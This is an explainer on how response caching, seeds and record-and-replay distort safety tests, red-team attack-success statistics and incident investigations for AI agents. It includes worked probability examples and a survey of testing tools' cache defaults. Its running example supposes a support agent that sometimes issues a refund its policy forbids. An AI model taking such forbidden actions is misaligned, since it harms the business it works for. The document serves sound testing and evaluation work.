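# How response caching and replay distort safety tests and incident reconstruction for AI agents

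## What response caching and replay are

Response caching saves a language model's answer to a request and returns it when the same request comes again, instead of running the model a second time. Replay does this for a whole run of a program. Developers save everything the model and its tools returned, then run the program again using those saved outputs. Both techniques help developers build AI agents, because model calls cost money and take time, and because two runs of the same test often give different results. Both also remove variation that returns once the agent works for real users. If an agent passes the same test a hundred times with a response cache on, all hundred passes may rely on answers the model generated in the first run.

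### An agent and its trajectory

An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The software sends the model a request, and the model answers with text. If the text asks for a tool, such as a database lookup or a payment, the software carries out the action, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, write one round of this loop as a chain:

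state → output → action → observation → next state

The running example is a customer-support agent settling a refund dispute. The state holds the customer's goal, the conversation so far, the refund policy, the list of available tools and the current condition of the order database. The output is short structured text that names a tool, such as `lookup_order` with an order number or `escalate_case`. The software parses that text into an action, the database returns an observation, and the observation becomes part of the next state.

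An agent's trajectory is the full sequence of model calls, tool calls and results in one run. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) treats it as the counterpart of the execution trace that programmers inspect when they debug ordinary software. In a fresh run, the model answers every call and nothing comes from storage.

The model retains no information between calls. Anthropic explains that its coding agent, Claude Code, therefore re-sends the full context with every message: the instructions, every earlier message and every tool result. The tenth request in a trajectory contains the previous nine answers, which matters for caching.

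### One call through a response cache

Suppose the support agent has read the customer's complaint and the software is about to ask the model for the next step. With a response cache, the software computes a cache key from the parts of the request that must match before it may reuse an answer. In a simple design, the key is a short fingerprint of the model's name, the messages, the tool definitions and the settings. The software then looks for that key in its store. If the key isn't there, the software sends the request to the model and saves the new answer under the key. If the key is there, the software returns the saved answer without running the model, and the rest of the agent's code continues as if the model had run.

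Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* (2026) describes a similar design. On the first run, Docker's agent tool cagent saves each request and response to a file. On later runs, it matches incoming requests against the file and returns the saved responses in milliseconds, with no network access. OpenAI's service attaches a new random ID to every tool call, which would make an exact comparison fail, so cagent normalises the IDs before matching. Any such system needs a rule for which parts of a request must match. If the rule covers too much, requests never match, and if it leaves out something relevant, such as the model version, the system returns a response recorded for a different request.

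To see what a match freezes, it helps to know how a model arrives at an answer. It builds text from tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each next token it computes a score for every candidate, and the software converts the scores *z* into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

*T* is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. Hydari and Iqbal give a toy example in which the support agent has four possible next steps, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 63.7% for looking up the order, 20.2% for escalating the case, 14.2% for asking a clarifying question and 1.9% for denying the request. At 0.5, the probability of looking up the order rises to 86.9%. At zero, the software takes the most likely token.

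Each fresh run samples from those odds again, while a response cache saves the first result and returns it on every repeat. If the first result was the lookup, every repeat looks up the order and the denial never appears. If it was the denial, every repeat denies the request, and the agent looks far worse than it is. The distortion can go either way, but a single sample will probably miss a rare outcome.

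An agent can repeat an entire earlier run from the cache. If the model's first response is cached and the tool returns the same result as before, the second request is identical to the one in the earlier run, so its response also comes from the cache. This continues for as long as the tools return the same results. If a tool returns anything different, even a changed timestamp, the next request no longer matches a cached key and the model generates a new response. Every later request includes the difference, so the rest of the run will usually be generated live too. A test suite can therefore mix runs that come entirely from the cache with runs that use it for only a few steps, and a count of passes does not distinguish them.

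### Prompt caches, semantic caches and seeds

"Cache" can also refer to a prompt cache, which still allows the output to vary. When a model reads a prompt, it computes intermediate states for the tokens. A provider's prompt cache stores those states for the beginning of the prompt, so the model can reuse them when a later request begins the same way. OpenAI states in its guide that the model still generates a new response and that identical requests may produce different outputs.

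The documentation on prompt caching is easy to misread. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* promises a response "identical to what you would get if prompt caching were not used". This means that caching does not alter the answer, though two fresh answers may still differ from each other. OpenAI's API reference describes one prompt-cache setting as a way "to cache responses for similar requests", and a reader who took that phrase literally would wrongly conclude that the service returns old answers.

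A semantic cache is a response cache that reuses stored answers for requests that are similar to earlier ones, even if they aren't identical. Typically, the software converts each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and returns a stored answer when a new request's numbers are close enough to an old one's. This is more awkward for testers than exact matching, because someone who rewords an attack to see whether the new wording works may receive the model's answer to the old wording.

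Developers sometimes fix the random seed to get the same stability. The seed is the starting number for the pseudo-random number generator used in sampling. It determines the generator's entire sequence but doesn't store an answer. Hydari and Iqbal show that two copies of a model will produce the same text if their weights, context, sampling code, arithmetic and generator states all match. Both copies then compute the same probabilities and draw the same random number, so they choose the same token, and the same reasoning applies to each token that follows.

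Commercial services rarely hold all of that fixed. In OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023), five requests with the same seed, a temperature of zero and the same reported server configuration returned four different texts. The model used is long out of date, but OpenAI still says that determinism is not guaranteed, and it now marks the seed setting as deprecated. Microsoft warns that some variation is "not uncommon" even when seed and configuration match, and LangChain, a maker of agent software, describes the seed for Google's models as a best effort.

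Temperature zero is not always available either. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers' models, Claude Sonnet 5 ignores the temperature setting. LiteLLM's *Day 0 Support* lists the setting as unsupported on Claude Opus 5. Developers who want exact repeats from such models have more reason to store the answers.

| Mechanism | What it keeps | Does the model run on a repeat? | Does it freeze the output? |
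|---|---|---|---|
| Response cache | The complete answer | No, if the key matches | Yes |
| Semantic cache | The complete answer, which it also returns for similar requests | No, if the request is close enough | Yes, across different wordings |
| Prompt cache | Intermediate computation for the start of the prompt | Yes | No |
| Fixed seed | No answer; it sets the starting point for the random draws | Yes | No, though repeats become more alike |

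### Record and replay in ordinary software

Replay is much older than language models. One example is rr, a debugging tool that began at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Some of Mozilla's many automated tests failed only occasionally, which made the underlying faults hard to study. The developers wanted to record such a failure once and then replay it as often as they liked.

*Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) builds on the observation that processors are mostly deterministic, meaning that the same instructions run from the same starting state give the same results. A recorder can therefore skip most of what the processor does, because the processor will recompute it during replay. The recorder draws a boundary around the program and saves every input that crosses it, along with the result of anything nondeterministic inside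 it. To replay the program, it runs the program again and supplies the saved values.

For rr, the boundary lies between the program and the core of the operating system. When Firefox asks the system to read a file, rr lets the call run and saves the result. During replay, rr stops the program at the same call, skips it and writes the saved bytes into memory. rr also has to reproduce the timing of events, so it runs one thread of the program at a time, records each switch between threads, and uses a counter in the processor to make each switch happen at the same point during replay.

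*To Catch a Failure*, a discussion among O'Callahan, Huey and other engineers, describes record and replay as close to "all or nothing", because a single missed source of nondeterminism can send the replay into a quite different state. It also makes a point that applies directly to agents, which is that recording separates reproducing a fault from debugging it, but someone still has to make the fault occur while the recorder is on. Mozilla's engineers ran some tests as many as 100,000 times without reproducing the failure. They then used a "chaos mode", which randomises the order in which threads run, to trigger failures that they could record and replay without further randomness.

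### When the recorded input is a decision

A recording of an agent run contains the inputs and outputs of the agent's model and tool calls. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes SymTrace, a tool that makes such recordings. Small hooks in the agent software copy each model request with its response, and each tool call with its result, while the calls still go to the live services. SymTrace then adds the order of events, the dependencies between them, and the task and configuration needed for a restart. The design is closer to Guo, Wang and colleagues' *R2* than to rr, because R2 saves the results of selected functions and returns them on replay without running the functions.

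Full replay runs the agent's code again, with every model and tool answer taken from the recording. When rr replays Firefox, it reruns Firefox's own logic on the recorded inputs, which allow only one outcome. Full replay of an agent reruns only the connecting code (the parser, the permission checks and the bookkeeping). The model's decision to issue a refund is read from the recording, as are database results and clock readings. Full replay can therefore show that a new permission check would have stopped the recorded refund, but it cannot show whether the model would order the refund again if given the same conversation. A model that samples its tokens could have responded in several ways, and the recording contains only one of them.

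Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, starts from this difference. Shah records and replays everything around the model but treats the model call as the one input that nobody can make deterministic. Shah therefore uses resampling, which means asking the model again from the same state to see how often it acts differently. Shah combines this with partial replay, in which some steps come from the recording and others run live. The steps before a chosen point stay as recorded, and the agent runs forward from there many times. One of Shah's methods needs repeated estimates of how often the run ends badly. Shah computes each estimate anew, because reusing them would shrink part of the measured variation to zero and "report false confidence".

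### Three sources of variation and three kinds of sameness

Fresh runs can differ because of token sampling, numerical effects in serving, and changes in the tools or the outside world, such as an updated database row or a web page that has disappeared. The serving effects arise because a provider processes many customers' requests together, and the mix can shift the arithmetic just enough to reverse a near tie between two tokens. Hydari and Iqbal use finer categories, with separate entries for how the software assembles the context and how it parses the answer. A seed addresses only sampling. A response cache hides both sampling and serving effects whenever it has a match, and full replay also hides changes in the outside world.

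Whether two runs gave "the same result" depends on the sense of the phrase. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, distinguish three:

- **Identical text.** Every character of the output matches.
- **The same distribution of outcomes.** Individual answers differ, but over many runs the agent refunds, escalates and refuses at the same rates.
- **The same meaning.** The wording differs while the substance, or the result of the task, stays put.

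In agents, similar wording is an unreliable sign of equivalent meaning or effect. Two apologies to a customer can share few words and mean the same thing, while two database queries that differ by one extra status value can select different customers, as in an example from Hydari and Iqbal. Joshi and colleagues also argue that pursuing identical text harms language models, a much more contentious claim, though they grant that identical text is very valuable for debugging and regression testing.

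A response cache is designed to return identical text for repeated requests, so its output reveals almost nothing about the range of responses the model might generate or how likely each one is. Safety questions are very often about that distribution. For example, the per-run failure rate is the probability that one fresh run on a given input ends in a particular harmful outcome, and estimating it requires fresh runs.

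The distinction matters for three kinds of work. Red-teamers attack an agent to find out what it can be made to do. They often report success within N attempts, which is the share of test inputs on which at least one of N attempts produces the harmful outcome. With caching, all N attempts can return the same stored answer, so they amount to a single attempt. Developers run regression tests after each change to check that nothing has broken. They often want stored answers for this, since any new failure must then come from their own code. Incident investigators need to know what the agent did, which they can learn from a good recording, and how likely it is to do it again, which requires running the model again.

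## What probability theory says about repeated tests served from a cache

Take an agent with a per-run failure rate of 2%. On one particular request, one fresh run in fifty ends with a refund that the policy forbids. A developer who doesn't know this runs the test 100 times. If the runs are fresh and independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the odds in another, each passes with probability 0.98 and all of them pass with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. The developer sees at least one failure with probability

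1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Now suppose a response cache holds one answer per request and the tools return the same results every time. The first run is fresh and the other 99 copy it, so there is a 2% chance that all 100 runs fail and a 98% chance that the developer sees no failures.

A clean result also supports a much weaker conclusion. The usual way to read one is to ask how high the failure rate could be before an unbroken series of passes became a 1-in-20 event. That upper bound *u* satisfies (1 − *u*)ⁿ = 0.05, so

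*u* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives this bound for small medical trials in which no patient suffers the adverse event. The bound is about 3% for 100 fresh runs and 95% for one run. After 100 passes, the developer with the cache can claim only the 95% bound, because those passes repeat a single run. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the shorthand 3/*n* for samples above 30 and warns that zero observed events do not prove zero risk.

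Many test suites fall between these extremes because some runs match the cache and others don't. If each run is either entirely fresh or an exact copy, only the fresh runs count toward the sample size.

| Fresh runs among the 100 | Chance of seeing a 2% failure | 95% upper bound if none fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 95% |
| 2 | 4% | 78% |
| 10 | 18% | 26% |
| 50 | 64% | 6% |
| 100 | 87% | 3% |

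Even 100 fresh runs miss this failure about one time in eight. A 95% chance of catching it takes 149.

### The average over many prompts

Caching does less damage when the developer wants an average over many different prompts. Suppose a test suite runs each of 100 prompts 50 times. Ten of the prompts have a 10% chance of failing on each run, and the other ninety never fail, so the true average failure rate is 1%.

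With a full cache, the stored answer to each of the ten risky prompts has a 10% chance of being a failure, so on average one prompt in the suite fails and the expected failure rate is again 1%. Caching leaves the expected rate unchanged whatever the individual prompts' failure rates are. The stored answer to prompt *i* is a failure with probability *p*ᵢ, so the expected rate over the suite is the average of the *p*ᵢ, and copying every answer 50 times doesn't change it.

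One answer to each of many prompts is in fact a sensible way to spend a small budget. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, split the variance of an average score over *n* questions with *T* fresh runs each into two parts:

Var = σ_b²/*n* + σ_w²/(*nT*)

Here σ_b² is the variance between questions, which differ in difficulty, and σ_w² is the variance between runs of the same question. For a fixed total of *nT* runs, the second term is constant, so it is best to use as many questions as possible. In the paper's example, with 400 runs and five times as much variance between questions as within them, 100 questions run four times each give a standard error 68% lower than ten questions run forty times each. With a full cache, *T* stays at 1 however often the suite runs, but this loses little precision if most of the variance lies between questions.

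All of this assumes that the stored answer is a random sample of the model's usual behaviour, but common developer habits can bias it. A developer who sees a newly recorded test fail may delete the recording and make another. If the developer does this once, a failure is stored only when both recordings fail, so a model that fails 2% of the time has a 0.04% chance of leaving a stored failure. If the developer keeps recording until the test passes, that chance falls to zero.

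Recording at temperature zero causes a different bias. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of a true-or-false test where the model's chance of a correct answer varies evenly from one third to one across questions. The average score is two thirds at a temperature of 1 but three quarters at zero, because at zero the model always gives its likelier answer. A rare failure that depends on a single token never appears at temperature zero, whereas a cache filled at the deployment temperature still has its 2% chance of recording it.

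### The error bar

Suppose the fully cached suite gives its expected result, with one prompt failing all 50 times and the other 99 passing. The log shows 50 failures in 5,000 runs. Treating these as independent, the developer computes a standard error of

√(0.01 × 0.99 / 5,000) ≈ 0.14 percentage points

The 5,000 results contain only 100 separate answers, each counted 50 times. The standard error calculated from 100 answers is about 1.0 percentage points, which is √50, or about seven, times the value calculated from 5,000. One failure in 100 independent trials is compatible with a true failure rate from about 0.03% to 5.4%, by the exact 95% interval.

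Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which social scientists developed for data that come in related groups. It starts from the ordinary standard error and adds a term for every pair of results in the same group:

SE_clustered = √[ SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ_c Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} (*s*ᵢ,c − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ,c − *s̄*) ]

In this formula, *s*ᵢ,c is the *i*th score in group *c*, *s̄* is the overall average and *n* is the total number of scores. If scores within a group are unrelated, the products tend to cancel, leaving the ordinary standard error. If they are identical, each group counts as one observation. The formula gives the correct standard error of 1.0 percentage points for the cached suite when each prompt's 50 results are treated as a group.

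Fresh repeats need this treatment too if the developer wants to generalise beyond the 100 prompts, because fifty fresh runs of one prompt still test only one prompt. For the suite above, the correct standard error with fresh runs is about 0.33 points if the prompts represent a larger population, and about 0.13 if only these 100 matter. The naive figure of 0.14 is therefore roughly right for fresh runs when only these 100 prompts matter, but badly wrong for cached runs in either case.

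On a real reading test, Miller found clustered standard errors about three times the naive ones. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for such calculations, attributes that ratio to sampling the same item repeatedly, but Miller measured it on different questions about a shared passage. Exact copies can produce a much larger ratio, as the factor of seven shows. The correction also requires a log that identifies which results belong together. Grouping by prompt is enough when the cache matches on exact text. With a semantic cache, two differently worded prompts may share an answer, so the analyst would have to group those prompts too.

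### Success within N attempts

Red-teamers often care less about the average than about whether a persistent attacker gets through at all. If one attempt on a prompt succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *N* independent attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

In the example suite, each risky prompt has about a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of failing at least once in 50 fresh runs, so the true share of prompts that fail within 50 attempts is just under 10%. A fully cached test makes only one real attempt per prompt and reports 1% on average. About 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), the cache stores no failures and the test reports zero.

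No later correction can recover success within *N* attempts from cached results, because that figure depends on how risk is spread across prompts, and one answer per prompt measures only the average. If all 100 prompts had a failure rate of 1%, success within 50 attempts would be about 39%. If one prompt always failed and the rest never did, it would be 1%. The expected cached result is 1% in both cases, as it is for the original suite.

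*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the success rate on a single attempt can differ from the success rate within many attempts, even without a cache. The researchers took 100 harmful prompts and drew 49 answers to each from Llama 2 chat models, under each of 49 sampling configurations. These models are old, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on them. The single-attempt success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while success within 49 attempts rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many prompts became less likely to succeed on any one attempt, but more of them went from practically no chance of success to a small one, which 49 attempts turn into a large one. With one stored answer per prompt, the researchers would have seen a nearly constant success rate and could have concluded that temperature hardly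 mattered.

They also criticise an earlier comparison of two attacks, which reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The 89% figure counted the best of 392 answers to each prompt, while the 31% figure counted a single answer. An attack with only a 1% chance per attempt would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. A cached test creates the same mismatch, but it is harder to notice because the single-attempt rate is labelled "within 50".

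Caching skews some measures in the other direction. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) count an attack as successful only if all *k* evaluations of it come out harmful. For independent attempts that probability is *p*ᵏ, which falls quickly as *k* grows. If every evaluation returns the same stored outcome, the probability stays at *p*, so the attack looks more dependable than it is. The same applies to an agent that has to pass every time. At a 90% pass rate, ten fresh runs all pass about 35% of the time, compared with 90% for ten cached runs.

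Caching can still be used. *Statistical Independence Aware Caching for LLM Workflows* (Dai, Jia and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to storing a single response for each prompt. Its tool, Mnimi, stores a sequence of independently generated responses instead. The programmer marks each part of a program as "repeatable", so that every call starts again from the beginning of the sequence, or "independent", so that each call takes the next unused response and asks the model for more when the store runs out. In a trial on a program that repairs ambiguous programming problems, the first run over 100 problems cost $1.10 and an exact replay cost nothing. Raising the number of generated programs from 20 to 40 per problem cost $0.84, against $1.68 without the cache.

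A cache with 50 independent answers per prompt can support a valid estimate of the probability of success within 50 attempts, but not within 500. Running the suite again adds no evidence, because the cache returns the same 50 answers.

### Trajectories that share their early steps

Several runs of an agent may share stored opening steps and then diverge, which makes their outcomes partly dependent. The correlation *r* between outcomes measures this dependence. It is 0 if one run's outcome doesn't help predict another's, and 1 if the outcomes always match.

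Suppose *k* runs each fail with probability *p*, and each pair has correlation *r*. The variance of a single outcome, scored 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, is *v* = *p*(1 − *p*). The variance of the sum contains *k* terms of size *v*, one for each run, and *k*(*k* − 1) terms of size *rv*, one for each ordered pair. Dividing by *k*² gives the variance of the average:

Var = (*v*/*k*) × [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

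The part in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which correlation inflates the variance. Dividing *k* by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent runs that would be equally informative about the average. For 100 runs at *r* = 0.5, the design effect is 50.5 and the effective sample size is about two. Adding more runs barely helps, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 2 in this case.

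Statisticians use the same formula for trials that assign whole classrooms or hospital departments to a treatment. In these trials, most correlations lie between 0 and 0.20, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*. A shared opening in an agent test can make *r* much higher, depending on where the dangerous decision occurs.

To see why, let *q* be the probability of failure once the opening steps are fixed. Some openings are riskier than others, so *q* varies, and its average is *p*. If the later steps run independently, the correlation between two runs with the same opening is

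*r* = Var(*q*) / [*p*(1 − *p*)]

Suppose the support agent misreads the refund policy early on in 4% of runs, and pays out wrongly in half of those runs and no others. The overall failure rate is 2%, as before. The variance of *q* is 0.04 × 0.5² − 0.02² = 0.0096, and dividing by 0.0196 gives *r* ≈ 0.49. If the cache supplies the opening, 100 live continuations will almost certainly include a failure if the stored opening contains the misreading, but only then. The test therefore has about a 4% chance of revealing the problem, compared with 87% for 100 fresh runs.

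Now suppose that the agent always reads the policy correctly but makes a careless mistake at the last step in 2% of runs. The opening doesn't affect whether a run fails, so *r* is zero, and 100 continuations give as much information as 100 fresh runs for less money.

A developer with only one stored opening can't tell which situation applies, because estimating *r* requires outcomes from several openings. Without some assumption about the opening, 100 clean continuations give no better upper bound on the overall failure rate than a single clean run does, which is 95%. Recording more openings helps far more than adding continuations. At *r* = 0.5, ten openings with ten continuations each provide about as much information as 18 independent runs, while one opening with 100 continuations provides about as much as two. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education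 research* similarly advises that the number of groups usually matters more than their size.

The design effect gives the exact variance of the average, but only a rough estimate of the chance of seeing any failure. At *p* = 2% and *r* = 0.01, 100 runs are worth about 50 independent runs, which suggests a 64% chance of seeing at least one failure. This figure is correct if two thirds of openings carry a 3% risk and the rest carry none. If instead one opening in 5,000 guarantees failure and all the others carry a risk just under 2%, *r* is the same but the chance is 86%.

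Sharing an opening is harmless when an investigator wants to know how often the agent fails after that particular recorded opening. The quantity to estimate is then *q*, and 100 live continuations give 100 independent observations for estimating it. Shah's resampling from a recorded state relies on this.

### Extrapolating to many attempts

Attackers can make thousands of attempts, but testers can rarely run that many for every prompt. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller test to predict the chance of success within a large number of attempts. Its method uses a Beta-Binomial model, in which each prompt has its own success probability θ. These probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, α and β. Given θ, the attempts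 on a prompt are independent, so the number of successes in *n* attempts follows a binomial distribution.

A prompt withstands *N* attempts with probability (1 − θ)ᴺ. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives, for large *N*,

success within *N* ≈ 1 − *C* × *N*^(−α)

where *C* is a constant that depends on α and β. The share of prompts that still hold out shrinks as a power of *N*. With α = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in attempts cuts it to a tenth.

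To use the model, Feng and colleagues count the successes on each prompt, find the α and β that make those counts most likely, and project forward from the success rate they observed within *n* attempts:

success within *N* ≈ 1 − (1 − success within *n*) × (*n*/*N*)^α

If attackers break 60% of prompts within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is about 80%.

They tested the method on 159 harmful requests, with three kinds of attack, two target models and two automated judges. Their forecasts of attack success within 1,000 attempts, based on 100 attempts per request, were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, was off by 12.04 points. It predicts that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed, whereas the Beta distribution allows for a low true rate, such as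 one in 500.

The basic model also implies that every prompt eventually breaks, which is wrong for the example suite, where ninety prompts never fail. Feng and colleagues extend the model by setting aside a fraction π of unbreakable prompts, so that success levels off at 1 − π. With π = 0.9, the curve levels off at 10%, which matches the example suite.

The independence assumption is harder to drop. Feng and colleagues assume that every attempt samples the attacker's prompt, the model's response and the judge's verdict afresh. If a cache stores one outcome per prompt, the number of successes for each prompt in a test of 100 attempts is either 0 or 100. The best-fitting Beta distribution then concentrates at 0 and 1, α falls towards zero, and the factor (*n*/*N*)^α approaches 1. The forecast for 1,000 attempts equals the figure for 100, which is the same as the figure for one. A developer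 would be falsely reassured that the risk doesn't grow with repeated attempts.

Partial caching does the same thing more subtly. Shared steps make the counts more extreme, and the extra spread shows up in the fit as differences between prompts.

The all-or-nothing pattern is easy to spot. If a prompt has a 10% success rate, the probability of 50 successes in 50 fresh attempts is 10⁻⁵⁰. If every prompt in a log either always fails or never fails, the developer should suspect a cache or a model whose answers hardly vary.

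### Where the numbers have to come from

The formulas calculate the chance of detection from a failure rate and a correlation, but both inputs have to come from elsewhere. The 2% failure rate and 0.5 correlation above are illustrations. Red-team experiments that count how often a model flips between refusing and complying can help estimate the failure rate. The correlation depends on the agent, the task and which steps the cache stores.

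Measurements show that agents vary a good deal between runs. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent five times in each of many configurations on four scientific tasks. In 42% of configurations, the agent submitted an answer in some runs and ran out of time in others. The share ranged from 18% on astronomy questions to 72% on predicting how RNA folds. They concluded that a reliable comparison of two configurations takes about five runs of each.

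Mustahsan and colleagues estimated the correlation between fresh runs of the same question, using 64 runs per question on GAIA, a test of general agent skills. It ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions to 0.77 for GPT-5 on the easiest. Runs of the same question agree partly because some questions are harder than others. It would be a mistake to use these figures as *r* in the design effect for a partly cached safety test, because they are based on correct answers rather than harmful actions, and the runs shared no stored steps.

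A developer could estimate *r* directly by recording several openings and running several live continuations from each, but this takes many runs when failures are rare. For the agent that misreads the policy in 4% of runs, none of ten fresh openings would contain the misreading about two-thirds of the time. The developer would then have no failures from which to estimate a correlation.

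## What testing tools do by default, from their documentation and bug reports

A developer who runs a test 100 times may get 100 samples or only one, depending on whether the testing tool reuses stored answers for repeated requests. The open-source program promptfoo, which is used to test prompts and red-team agents, reuses them by default, according to its *Caching* documentation. DSPy, a framework for building programs out of model calls, does the same, and its *Language Models* documentation warns that repeating a call returns the same output unless the user turns the cache off.

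AG2 and AutoGen are related frameworks for building groups of agents. AG2's *LLM Caching* describes a disk cache that is on by default "for backward compatibility", while newer versions of AutoGen store nothing until the developer adds a separate caching component. Caching is also off by default in two evaluation tools, according to Inspect's *Caching* and lmms-eval's *Response Cache*. Inspect comes from the UK AI Security Institute, and lmms-eval tests models that handle images and other media.

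| Tool | On by default? | What must match | Repeat number in the key? | How long entries last | Sign of a cache hit in the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | No | Model name and server address, messages, settings, tools | Yes, unless the developer switches it off | 1 week | None documented |
| promptfoo | Yes | Provider and its configuration, prompt, test variables where they apply | Each repeat has a separate store, since April 2026 | 14 days | `cached=true` |
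| DSPy | Yes | All request arguments except credentials and, in the 2025 code, the server address | Only if the developer supplies a `rollout_id` | No time limit documented | Missing usage data |
| AG2, older AutoGen interface | Yes | The request and a number called `cache_seed` | No, but the developer can change `cache_seed` | No time limit documented | No proper logging as of February 2025 |
| AutoGen, newer versions | No | Messages, tools, output format, extra arguments | No | Until the developer clears the store | `cached=True` |
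| lmms-eval | No | Model, task, test item, generation settings | No, but it stores only deterministic requests | No time limit documented | None documented |

### How the tools handle repeats

Inspect calls each repeat of a test an epoch and includes the epoch number in the cache key. If a developer runs the refund test for 50 epochs with the cache on, the model still generates 50 separate answers the first time. Setting `per_epoch=False` removes the epoch number from the key, so identical requests in different epochs match. Even with the default setting, the key doesn't distinguish identical requests within one epoch. If a test set lists the same prompt 50 times and runs for a single epoch, the later requests can match the first.

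lmms-eval has no repeat number in its key and avoids the problem in another way. It stores an answer only if the request is deterministic, by which its developers mean that the temperature is zero, sampling is off and the request asks for a single answer. All other requests go to the model, and the cache never returns their answers. The code in LM Evaluation Harness' *LM Base Class*, from a widely used tool for testing language models, has a similar rule and skips the cache when a request turns sampling on.

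lmms-eval stores responses only for requests it classifies as deterministic, which protects a developer who repeats a test at a deployment temperature above zero. The rule gives less protection at temperature zero, because hosted models can still return different answers to identical requests. The temperature setting also has no effect on some current models. If a developer sends a temperature of zero to such a model, lmms-eval will classify the request as deterministic and store one sampled answer.

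lmms-eval also includes an older cache, which developers switch on with an environment variable. Within a directory for each model, its key consists of only the task name and the ID of the test item. A developer who changes the temperature or rewords the prompt can therefore get the old answer back. The older cache also keeps only the model's final message. If the model called tools on the way to that message, the stored result omits the calls, so a safety check that looks for a forbidden tool call would have nothing to find.

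### Keys that leave something out

promptfoo's developers have had to add missing parts to their cache keys at least twice. One contributor, typpo (2024), in *fix*, added the test's variables to the key for model connections written in Python. Without them, two tests with the same prompt text but different variables could share an answer.

The second omission concerned web requests, whose headers promptfoo's code still removed before computing the cache key in April 2026. Headers often carry the credentials that identify a user. If a red-teamer sent the same question from two accounts to check that one couldn't see the other's data, the second account could receive the first account's stored answer, and the test would no longer compare the two. The current guide lists headers among the parts of a web request that must match before promptfoo reuses a stored answer.

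The cache key in the newer version of AutoGen omits the model's name and the setting that determines whether the model must call a tool. By default each cache has its own store in memory, so two models' answers don't normally mix. But if a developer connects both models' caches to one disk store, a test of the second model can return the first model's answers, and the two models will appear to behave identically.

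DSPy's cache key includes the model's name, but the code in DSPy's *Raise temperature when doing multiple rollouts (and warn otherwise)*, from 2025, leaves out the server's address. Suppose a team runs its own model and serves the versions from before and after safety training under the same name, at two addresses. If the team tests the old version first, the test of the new version can return the old version's cached answers, and the safety training will seem to have had no effect.

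Scenario is a tool for testing agents in simulated conversations. According to LangWatch's *Cache*, Scenario's cache key by default ignores `self`, the object to which a cached function belongs. If the agent's instructions are stored on that object, a developer can rewrite them, rerun a regression test and get answers that the model gave under the old instructions. Developers can prevent this by giving the cache a new name after each change, such as "v2" after "v1".

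### What the results reveal about cache hits

The previous section's calculations depend on the number of fresh runs, which a log shows only if it marks cache hits. Promptfoo and the newer version of AutoGen explicitly label each reused answer. DSPy's users have to infer reuse from indirect signs such as response time and token usage. In an example from DSPy, the first call takes 4.4 seconds and reports 241 tokens of usage, while the repeat returns the same answer in half a millisecond and reports none. Inspect's documentation describes commands for listing and clearing the cache, but no marker on individual results.

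Documentation and code can show what a tool will do with a given request, but not how often caching has affected published safety results. That depends on which settings each researcher used, and finding out would require the original logs with cache hits marked. Defaults aren't good evidence of those settings, because some researchers override them by turning caching on in Inspect or off in promptfoo.

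Many tool developers openly promote identical results as a benefit of caching. *Response Caching*, from the documentation of Agno, another agent framework, lists "Consistent Testing" among the advantages, and Ragas, a library for scoring model outputs, lists reproducibility. Identical results do help with some jobs. A developer who is adjusting a scoring program needs the model's answers to stay the same so that any change in the scores comes from the program, and Inspect recommends caching for this purpose. The failures below happen when a developer wants new answers but gets cached ones.

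### Repeats that are copies

Suppose a developer builds the support agent with AG2's older interface and runs the refund test 50 times in a loop. The request and the `cache_seed` are the same every time, so if the database results don't change either, the last 49 runs reuse the model responses cached in the first. The cache is stored on disk, so restarting the program doesn't clear it.

In February 2025, a user reported in *Misleading cache behavior* (huangy6, 2025) that it took an hour to find out why code that should have made independent generations did not. The cause was two settings with conflicting defaults. `cache` defaults to `None`, which suggests that caching is off, but `cache_seed` has a default value that turns on the disk cache.

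A maintainer agreed that the behaviour was not properly documented or logged. The project labelled the report a documentation issue and closed it eight days later, after another pull request. This is a single case and doesn't concern a safety test, but it shows that someone who specifically wanted independent answers could miss the default. huangy6 noticed the problem and traced it, but a developer who expects an agent to pass every time has less reason to be suspicious when it does.

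According to the AG2 guide, `cache_seed` controls stored answers, but its name may add to the confusion because it resembles the random seed that some model providers accept. Developers can turn the cache off by setting `cache_seed` to `None`, or give each repeat a different `cache_seed` to get new answers and still save them for later.

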